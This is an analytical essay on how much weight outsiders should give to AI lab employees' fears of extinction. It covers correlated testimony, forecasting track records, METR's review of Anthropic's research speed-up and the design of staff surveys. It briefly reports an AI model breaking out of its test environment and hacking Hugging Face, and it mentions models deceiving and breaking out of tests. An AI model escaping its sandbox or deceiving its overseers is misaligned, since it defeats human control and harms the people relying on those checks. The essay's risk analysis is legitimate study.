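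The best way to tell copying from release is to look at what people said before 8 September, and most of what has come to light favours release. Sun had been interviewing researchers at frontier labs off the record, for about an hour each. She told Qureshi, in an interview for 80,000 Hours, that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody was "not an uncommon belief" among them. Qureshi dates the recording to 4 June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned. The July letter came two months before the resignation, and Lichtenberg notes that OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic signed it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the September panic as the moment when millions of people discovered a debate that leading researchers had been having routinely.

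There is earlier evidence for some individuals too. Hubinger was the lead author of a 2019 paper on how a trained model could end up with its own goals. In an online discussion some years ago, another participant said that Hubinger had once put the chance of doom at 80%. If that is right, he was not following Coxon, and "more than 10%" may have been cautious. ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal profile, reports that Benton had left Anthropic in August with his own public warning. Lichtenberg, however, describes him as still working there in September.

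The figures also vary more than one would expect if people were copying a number. Hubinger and Nanda said 10% or more, Irving about 50% and Williams 70%, while Wolfe declined to give a figure. Most of the staff who posted were very likely revealing a view they already held, though for Wolfe, Wang and others who are less well known, outsiders would need dated private messages, or forecasts recorded before September, to be sure. Mowshowitz calls what happened a preference cascade, the usual name for a chain of this kind.

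Copying is a better explanation of how the fear spread among the public. Lichtenberg applies an idea from Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo, and many readers then heard the same claim on television and from politicians. Lab staff had been hearing it for years, so a few more days of repetition can't have changed their minds much.

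### Where they got the idea

The staff may not be independent witnesses, even though they weren't copying Coxon in September. They could have learned the same belief from the same people ten years earlier.

Coxon's history has several such links. According to ChinaTechNews, he found *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the danger of AI, while still at school. After university he joined London's rationalists, part of a movement devoted to careful reasoning that grew largely around Yudkowsky's writing. He lived in a shared house in London that attracted several future AI insiders, including the man who now runs Anthropic's national security testing. He and Benton had competed for Britain in the same mathematics contest as teenagers, and three of his teammates later worked at AI labs. Kokotajlo urged him towards resigning during a walk in Berkeley. An outsider who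 counts Coxon, Benton and Kokotajlo as three separate witnesses is probably counting some of the same evidence more than once.

Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher, makes a harsher case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, but says Coxon belonged to an organised ideological group before he worked at a lab. Goertzel means a group centred on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long supported work on AI risk. Newport guesses that a Silicon Valley faith in salvation through technology influenced Altman, Amodei and many of their employees. If so, their hopes and fears about superintelligence both come from a conviction that it is coming, which they may have absorbed from the same source.

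Qureshi described a community in which many people live together, read the same books, go to the same parties and use the same jargon. Sun agreed that this insularity matters, though the two were discussing why the industry misjudges the public. For example, insularity has left AI researchers surprised that most Americans don't want a life of leisure on a government income. It could also lead them to make the same mistakes about extinction.

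But even if insiders read the same book, their fears may not come from the book alone. Coxon read Bostrom as a schoolboy and still spent three years making models more capable. He noticed when safety staff left OpenAI, but wasn't alarmed at first. He told the Journal that the real shock came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's model broke out of its test and hacked Hugging Face. The book helped him interpret that event, which made the danger seem close.

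Nearly everyone at the labs was reacting to the same event. If one break-out made a thousand employees more worried, their fears are a thousand judgments of one incident rather than a thousand separate signs of danger. Most of those judgments also relied on the same ideas about what the incident meant. They may still be worth something, because some of the employees understand the technical details better than outsiders do.

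### Disagreement and other routes

People inside the labs disagree more than the September posts suggest. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote some years ago that some of his colleagues were very pessimistic and others optimistic, and that they debated the question a good deal. ChinaTechNews reports that arguments about self-improving AI intensified in Slack channels and staff meetings at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

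Sun heard a wide range of opinions too. Her interviewees included libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics. Almost all of them believed that AI would soon destroy many jobs. They differed on the larger questions, and the more common view was that AI done right would make the world better than ever. A few influential people she met elsewhere in the industry didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge. She gave no figures and hadn't taken a random sample, but people speaking off the record had little reason to repeat their company's official position.

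*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety specialists, the group one would most expect to share the same beliefs. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by AI whose goals differ from ours. But the interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and the field was split on many important questions.

Disagreement like this suggests that the insiders think for themselves to some extent, and it makes dissent easier, as one person giving the right answer did in Asch's experiments. Both are reasons to give each insider's testimony more weight, including the testimony of those who aren't afraid. An outsider who cites the optimists as evidence that the labs are open-minded should therefore count their testimony as well as the pessimists'.

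Calm can also spread through a profession. The AI researcher who wrote *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, 2023) knew the arguments for extinction risk before 2012 but assumed that other researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher was convinced that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. If thousands of researchers each stayed calm because the others did, their calm should not be counted as thousands of independent pieces of evidence that AI is safe.

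The most useful witnesses are people who didn't get their fear from the rationalists. Hinton and Bengio, who spent decades working on neural networks, seem not to have got theirs that way. Hinton had thought that general AI was decades away and changed his mind late in his career. But the two have worked together for years, so their views are not fully independent. Turner, the former DeepMind researcher, is useful because he has challenged what his community taught him. In 2024 he published an essay arguing that many of the standard arguments for extinction risk are wrong. His September post, however, was mostly about what other researchers believe.

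If 300 frightened people all come from one circle with a correlation of 0.5, they count as about two independent witnesses. If they come in equal numbers from three circles, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each and 0.1 between them, they count as a little over four. The published researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys come closest to being a separate circle. They work in many countries and institutions, and few of them can belong to Coxon's social circle. Their median estimate of 5% or 10% covers a longer period and a broader kind of disaster than Hubinger's figure does, and some of them had hardly thought about the question. Even so, their estimate is better support for taking the danger seriously than another hundred posts from Anthropic.

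## What insiders know, and how good their forecasts have been

Colleagues who read the same books and influence one another can still know things that independent outsiders don't. Lab staff use new models before the public does, and they can see how the next ones are turning out. How much this knowledge strengthens their fear as evidence depends on what it is about. Hubinger's 10% estimate depends on his views about what models can do now, how fast they will improve, and whether the result will be catastrophic. Insiders know more than outsiders about all three questions, but they get better feedback on some than on others.

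| Claim | What insiders see that outsiders don't | When insiders learn whether they were right |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do now | Unreleased models and full test results | Within hours or days |
| How fast models will improve | Training runs in progress, unpublished methods, how much of the research AI does | Within months or a few years |
| Whether the result will be catastrophe | Failures that the lab has not disclosed | Possibly never |

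### From today's models to 2030

Insiders' claims about current models are the easiest to trust because they can be tested. A researcher who thinks an unreleased model can find security flaws can test that the same day, and if the company later sells the model, thousands of customers can check too.

But insiders seem to differ from the public less in their view of present models than in what they expect of future ones. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to the American public. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, reports that 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI can already do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public.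 Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

The staff may expect more because of what they have seen. Of those surveyed, 59% said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. But people who join Anthropic presumably had high hopes for AI already, and a single survey can't show how much of the difference comes from those earlier views and how much from what they have seen since. The main findings also concern work and the economy, so they don't show how many of the staff expect a catastrophe.

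### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was a better test of what insiders know about the speed of progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

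The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

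METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to more complex work. Outsiders also cannot check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's best evidence.

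Still, the assessment suggests that insiders knew something about speed that careful outsiders had missed. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the labs, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times. The unreleased models also rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for that view.

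Other public data were just as hard to interpret. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Total revenue would have grown faster even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had sped up, because Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year, compared with 3- to 4-fold for OpenAI, and was becoming a larger part of the total.

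METR's staff had expected little, but after seeing the internal evidence they moved towards insiders' view, as one would expect if insiders' beliefs about speed came from evidence. The same access did not convince METR that Anthropic's mid-July models already posed a high risk of catastrophe.

### Twice the progress, ten times the work

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calls the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She reasons that AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress.

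Models improve through more computing power and better methods. Suppose, for illustration, that each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' work, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra also allows for the easiest ideas running out and estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much, with a lot of uncertainty.

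Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds the match surprisingly close, but it is weak support, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR showed this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. When allowed to use AI tools, they took 19% longer to finish their tasks, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge the effect. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because calibrated answers to questions like these are hard to get.

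### Who saw AI progress coming

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The institute's paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions it could score by 2025. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests, and both groups underestimated its performance.

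| What AI achieved | Chance the experts gave it | Chance the superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

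On average, the experts gave these outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts were more accurate, though they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. They were not a sample of lab staff, so their lead shows that knowing the field helps but is little evidence about whether working at a frontier lab does.

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who are better known for their views on extinction, also made forecasts about the olympiad. In November 2021 Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Once AI won gold, someone who had thought them equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should have favoured Yudkowsky by about two to one. He was also the more pessimistic about extinction, but this is one question, and even he thought the result unlikely.

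Later forecasts have had the same fault. In 2025 the institute started a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about superintelligence.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos. Both groups also expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had when asked nine months earlier, and the superforecasters raised their forecasts about twice as much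 as the experts did.

The panel still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take decades. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it did. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

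Specialists in measuring AI have also underestimated how fast it would improve. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this forecast already looked much too low. METR had estimated that a model released in February could do 12-hour tasks at the same success rate, with a margin of error from about 5 to 66 hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

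### What lab leaders predicted

Lab leaders have often made the opposite mistake. On 10 March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. In April the head of Microsoft put AI's share of his company's code at 20% to 30%, and the head of Google put it at more than 30% at his. By September AI was writing far less than 90% of the world's code. In October Amodei said his forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with.

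Amodei's forecast was wrong about programmers in general but roughly right about Anthropic, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Amodei could see where his own engineers were heading, but he overestimated how soon other programmers would follow.

Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016, when he worked at Google. He said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Five years later, hospitals were still short of radiologists. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about reading images and got the timing wrong. Like Amodei, he knew more about the software than about the profession in his forecast.

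Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". On most readings he was wrong, because models in 2025 reached medal-level scores at olympiads but still failed at ordinary office tasks. Forecasts this vague are hard to score, which is one reason forecasters can keep making them.

Kokotajlo did much better. In August 2021, he published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, in which chatbots became popular and companies spent more and more on training. Much of it happened. He had not yet worked at OpenAI or any other frontier lab, so his success is evidence of good judgement about public information. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, whose timeline many readers considered wildly fast, but Mowshowitz notes that, by METR's estimate, the speed-up of AI research is several months ahead of that scenario.

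Lab leaders have made fewer forecasts of harm with specific dates. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution, so this was more a false alarm than a failed prediction.

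Amodei told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. The three years ended in July 2026, and no such attack has come to light. But his forecast was about whether people would be able to carry out attacks, and in May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. If those safeguards worked, the absence of an attack is weak evidence about whether he was right. A warning that leads people to take precautions may never be clearly tested, unlike a claim about how much code AI writes, which outsiders can check by counting.

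Ball thought that most of the insiders' predictions had been wrong, while Bregman thought that those who warned of catastrophe had been right for ten years. Some famous forecasts support each view, but they are not a fair sample because people remember the most striking successes and failures. The scored questions are better evidence, and they count against Ball's idea that people close to AI overestimate what it will be able to do. Both AI specialists and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on measured tasks. Lab leaders have been wrong more often about how quickly the rest of the world would change, and extinction would be the largest such change.

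### Did the better forecasters fear extinction more?

The 2022 tournament also asked about human extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. They disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median AI expert 3%. Participants discussed the questions for four months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

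The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of long-range risks and found correlations that were all close to zero. More accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so this comparison gives outsiders no reason to side with the superforecasters.

However, the test was not very sensitive. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in skill to compare with their extinction estimates. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. For example, forecasters were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen, which doesn't show how well they judge superintelligence.

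On the AI questions alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters and were also more worried about AI. That favours the worried side a little. But all four AI results showed rapid progress, so anyone who always expects rapid progress would have done well. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end.

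In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The researchers suspect that people look harder for evidence that supports their own view when they are less likely to be embarrassed soon by a wrong forecast. The most concerned participants also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run.

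But an honest forecaster could show the same pattern. Someone who thinks AI will be safe until it becomes far more capable than people should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2090. A sceptic would make the same forecasts for 2024, so outsiders could not use scores on short-range questions to tell which of the two was right about 2090.

### Skill without feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly confident people can judge, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters who made excellent decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out why they disagreed about when to trust experts' intuitions, and found that they mostly agreed. Both thought that experts develop reliable intuition only in an environment regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen,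 and only through long practice with feedback that shows whether they were right.

Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is no sign of skill. A fire commander and someone who forecasts political events many years ahead may feel equally sure. But the commander sees many burning buildings, which behave in fairly regular ways, and soon finds out what each one does next, while the forecaster has neither regular patterns nor quick feedback to learn from.

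They also describe what they call fractionated expertise, when professionals have real skill in some parts of their work but not in others, and don't notice where it ends. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, and after thousands of remarks may be very good at predicting reactions, but seldom learns how patients are doing ten years later. Long experience may make the therapist confident about predicting both the immediate reaction and the long-term outcome.

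AI researchers are well placed to learn how fast models improve. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Their prediction was very nearly right. Particular skills were harder to predict, but researchers can check those predictions when the model is ready.

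No one has had that kind of practice with extinction, but insiders do learn from smaller failures. A researcher can predict whether a training method will stop a model from deceiving its users, and learn the answer within weeks. So Hubinger's experience should make him a good judge of how well alignment methods work on current models. To reach his 10% estimate, he also has to judge whether those methods would work on a superintelligence, which may fail in ways that no current model can, and whether people could recover if the methods failed.

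Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition. A person with no relevant practice can still reach a correct conclusion by reasoning, so the conditions give no reason to think extinction is unlikely. But if an insider's belief comes from reasoning that anyone can follow, outsiders should judge that reasoning, and the insider's years at the lab add little evidence.

### The certainty trough

Practice can also teach experts how much they don't know. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed this while studying nuclear missile guidance for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions lay behind them. For instance, the United States tested its long-range missiles over the Pacific and had never flown one over the North Pole towards the Soviet Union. Officials who relied on the missiles but had not produced the figures tended to be much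 surer of their accuracy. Outside the missile programmes, opponents and people who preferred bombers also had doubts.

MacKenzie drew this as a curve of uncertainty against distance from the work. Uncertainty starts high among the people doing the work, drops among those one step away, and rises again among those furthest off. He called the dip the certainty trough.

At a frontier lab, the people who train and test models would be at the near end of the curve, while sales staff, investors and government customers might be in the trough. If the pattern holds, researchers should be less sure than those groups that a lab can control its models. Marks fits this description, since he wrote that developers' methods can nudge a model but can't robustly align it. Customers who rely on the developers' word have no better reason than the developers to be sure that a model can be controlled.

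The same pattern should make researchers unsure about disaster. Hubinger's "more than 10%" seems to fit that, but the 70% that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave does not. MacKenzie also based the trough on his impressions, and the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen later found exceptions among scientists who build climate models. Some had become too attached to their models to see the faults, and meteorologists who worked with observations could be more critical.

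Nobody has built a superintelligence, so it is also unclear who counts as close to the work. Coxon spent three years working closely on how today's models learn, but he has no more experience than anyone else with the machines he fears.

### If they were right about speed

Defenders of the insiders can fairly reply that catastrophe depends on how capable AI becomes. In 2022 many people ignored the argument that AI could cause extinction because they thought powerful enough AI was generations away. So far, people who expected faster progress have been closer to the truth. They may still be wrong about extinction, but outsiders have one less reason to dismiss them.

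How much this should raise an outsider's estimate of the danger depends on why that estimate was low. The insider in an earlier example multiplied a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that it turns against people and a 40% chance that it then kills everyone, and got 10%. A sceptic who accepts the last two figures but gives only a 5% chance of superintelligence in that time gets 1%. If evidence about speed persuades this sceptic to accept the insider's 50%, the estimate rises to 10%. Another sceptic may already accept that 50% but give a 10% chance that the AI turns against people and a 4% chance that it then kills everyone, which makes 0.2%. Evidence about speed alone gives this second sceptic no reason to change the estimate.

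Superforecasters seem to be more like the second sceptic, at least over the whole century. In 2026 their median estimate of the chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%. If the superforecasters who gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 also thought AGI was 80% likely by then, becoming certain of its arrival would raise their extinction estimate only to about 0.48%. In that case, most of their disagreement with Hubinger must be about what happens after AGI arrives.

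Over ten years, the speed of AI progress matters much more. The dates given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If AI can't kill everyone before it reaches that level, someone who accepts those dates can agree with Hubinger's 10% by 2036 only if they think AGI would probably kill everyone, and almost at once. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 doesn't need to believe anything so extreme.

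Faster progress could also make AI more dangerous, since it leaves less time to find the alignment plan that Hubinger says Anthropic lacks. If so, an outsider who learns that AI research has doubled in speed should raise their estimate of how dangerous superintelligence would be, as well as the chance that it arrives soon. How much to raise it depends on how much alignment research can speed up too, which METR's figures for progress on benchmarks don't measure.

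## What outside observers and lab leaders should trust or discount

Insiders get much better feedback on some questions than on others, so outsiders should give a lot of weight to some of what insiders offer and very little to the rest. This list ranks what they offer from most to least useful and gives the main reason for each ranking.

1. Specific reports of how a model behaved or how fast research is going, because other people can check them.
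2. Admissions about the speaker's own work, such as Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, because the speaker knows the subject and gains little by admitting it.
3. Changes of mind after joining a lab, because a fear that someone did not yet have cannot be the reason they joined.
4. The views of staff who took their jobs for reasons unrelated to safety, because their careers do not depend on the danger being great.
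5. Exact probabilities of extinction, because nobody has had the practice or feedback needed to estimate them well.
6. Counts of insiders who agree, because colleagues who share books, friends and evidence also share mistakes.
7. Reassurance from people who profit by it, because they would probably offer it whether or not AI was safe.

Reassurance from a head of safety research deserves far more weight, because it goes against the team's interests.

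Anthropic's figures on its own use of AI are a good example of a report that outsiders can check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) write in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They also followed the same employees over time and found that each produced more after adopting new AI tools. This is better evidence than a comparison of users with non-users, because the most productive people may adopt tools first. But Anthropic was measuring itself, and producing more code doesn't always mean producing better code. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how AI speeds up its work, so outsiders can see whether later figures agree with these.

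Changes of mind are harder to check because few insiders put their views on record before they join. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, recorded his in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, shortly before he started at Anthropic in November 2025. In 2021 he had estimated about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and he later raised this to more than 10%. If he gives a new figure after some years at Anthropic, outsiders can compare it with his earlier ones. But he made the first increase while he was still outside the labs, so another increase would not by itself show that the job had caused it.

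Head counts are a poor guide, partly because the result depends so much on whom you count. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov poll said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Hardly anyone treats that majority as evidence about superintelligence. A month earlier, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center had told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that AI experts were far more optimistic than the public. Someone can make experts look calm by citing Pew's experts, or frightened by citing the September posts.

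Most people hear this testimony through the news. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that reporting on AI tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. Readers can look for what the insider saw, when they saw it, and what they believed beforehand, details that many stories leave out.

### A rough calculation

Take again the outsider who starts with a 10% chance that a well-informed estimate of the risk would be high, and who then hears a hundred like-minded insiders voice fear. If they count as two independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, then

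odds after = odds before × 1.5² = 1/9 × 2.25 = 1/4,

which is a chance of 20%. The table changes one figure at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Figure | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance (10%) | 1% | 2% | 50% | 69% |
| Likelihood ratio (1.5) | 1 | 10% | 3 | 50% |
| Independent witnesses (2) | 1 | 14% | 3 | 27% |

An outsider's estimate of the danger before weighing insiders' fears matters most, because reasonable people start with such different estimates. Insiders can't supply this starting estimate, so an outsider has to base it on the public arguments and all other evidence about the danger.

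Better evidence about the insiders could change the likelihood ratio. If a survey showed that most of them became afraid at work, and that similar engineers elsewhere did not, an outsider might reasonably raise the ratio from 1.5 to 3 and arrive at a probability of 50%. Another hundred signatures would barely change the result. The number of frightened insiders matters only if they think much more independently than they seem to, so an outsider who relies on that number needs good evidence of their independence.

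### How not to ask the staff

Lab leaders can learn much more than outsiders can about what their staff believe and why, but only if they ask well. In early 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate AI research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes in detail.

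The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so staff had to tick the same box whether they meant 49% or 0.1%. Staff read in the introduction that their answers would help rule a higher danger level in or out. One table had questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

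Five of the 16 gave a more worrying answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five directly to ask for clarification, but didn't do so with people who gave reassuring answers. Four of the five then chose the lowest option, and the fifth never answered directly. METR had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw clear potential for groupthink and professional or social pressure.

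METR agreed that the risk from this model was very low, but for other reasons, including that the public had used it for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option below 1% or a blank where people could write any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to say how long each person had used the model.

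### How to ask them

A survey about catastrophe should name the outcome and the date, let people write any number, and ask what most changed their mind. It should also break the estimate into steps, such as whether superintelligence will arrive, whether it will turn against people and whether it could then kill them all. Anthropic's August survey shows why separate questions help. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030 on average, while American workers expected 28%. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups disagreed much more about what AI would be able to do than about the consequences. Separate questions could also show leaders whether their frightened and calm staff disagree about how fast AI will advance,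 whether it will be aligned or whether it could kill everyone. Labs should be able to survey enough staff, since the August survey reached over a thousand employees.

The lab should ask the same people the same questions every six months or so. This makes anonymity harder, because someone has to link each person's answers. An outside body could hold the list of names and give managers only totals, leaving out teams so small that their members would be easy to identify.

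New recruits should answer before their first day. This is urgent at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an investor's estimate that half the staff have been there for less than about nine months. A workforce this new must have brought many of its beliefs with it. People who leave should answer on their way out and again a year later, when they depend less on the company's goodwill.

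Staff should also write down their estimates before discussing them. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Amodei leads Anthropic through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company. If employees recorded an estimate before and after one of these talks, the difference would show how far Amodei had moved them. A rise may be an improvement if the talk contained new data, but is more likely to be deference if it didn't.

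Asch's participants conformed far less when one other person gave the right answer, so leaders should protect people who disagree. At Anthropic the dissenters may be engineers who think the fear is overblown, while at a lab that talks mainly about products they may be the people who are afraid. Appointing a devil's advocate seems a weak substitute. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that groups came up with more solutions when a member truly disagreed than when one was playing the role.

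Leaders can also use short-range forecasts to decide whose judgement to trust. Staff could predict how many times models will break out of their test environments in the next six months, or whether a new training method will halve a model's rate of deception. The lab can score these forecasts and give the best forecasters more say on similar questions. It should not assume that these forecasters are also the best judges of extinction risk, since accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament.

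Finally, leaders need someone outside the company to check their conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's autumn assessment required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment for it. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not. In the autumn, Anthropic could redact confidential material, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. A similar arrangement would suit a staff survey. Without one, few outsiders are likely to believe the results, because Anthropic (2026) found in its own polling that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

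### Paying people to be honest

Anonymity removes a reason to lie but gives people no reason to think hard or answer frankly. Teachers can reward correct answers because they know what the correct answers are, but nobody can look up what an employee really believes. The psychologist Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way round this. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

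score = log (actual share who gave the answer / average predicted share).

The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together and takes a root. Suppose a lab asks whether AI is at least 10% likely to kill everyone within ten years. If 30% answer yes, against an average prediction of 20%, each of them scores log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If 70% answer no, against an average prediction of 78%, each of them scores about −0.11. (Geometric means need not add up to 100%.)

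Honest answers score well because people's own opinions affect their guesses about other people. A frightened employee may think that only a quarter of colleagues are afraid, but calm employees will tend to guess even fewer. The frightened employee should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, which is a reason to choose it despite being in the minority. Prelec proved that truthful answers earn the highest expected score if everyone else answers truthfully too. The proof also requires a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and reason correctly from their own opinions.

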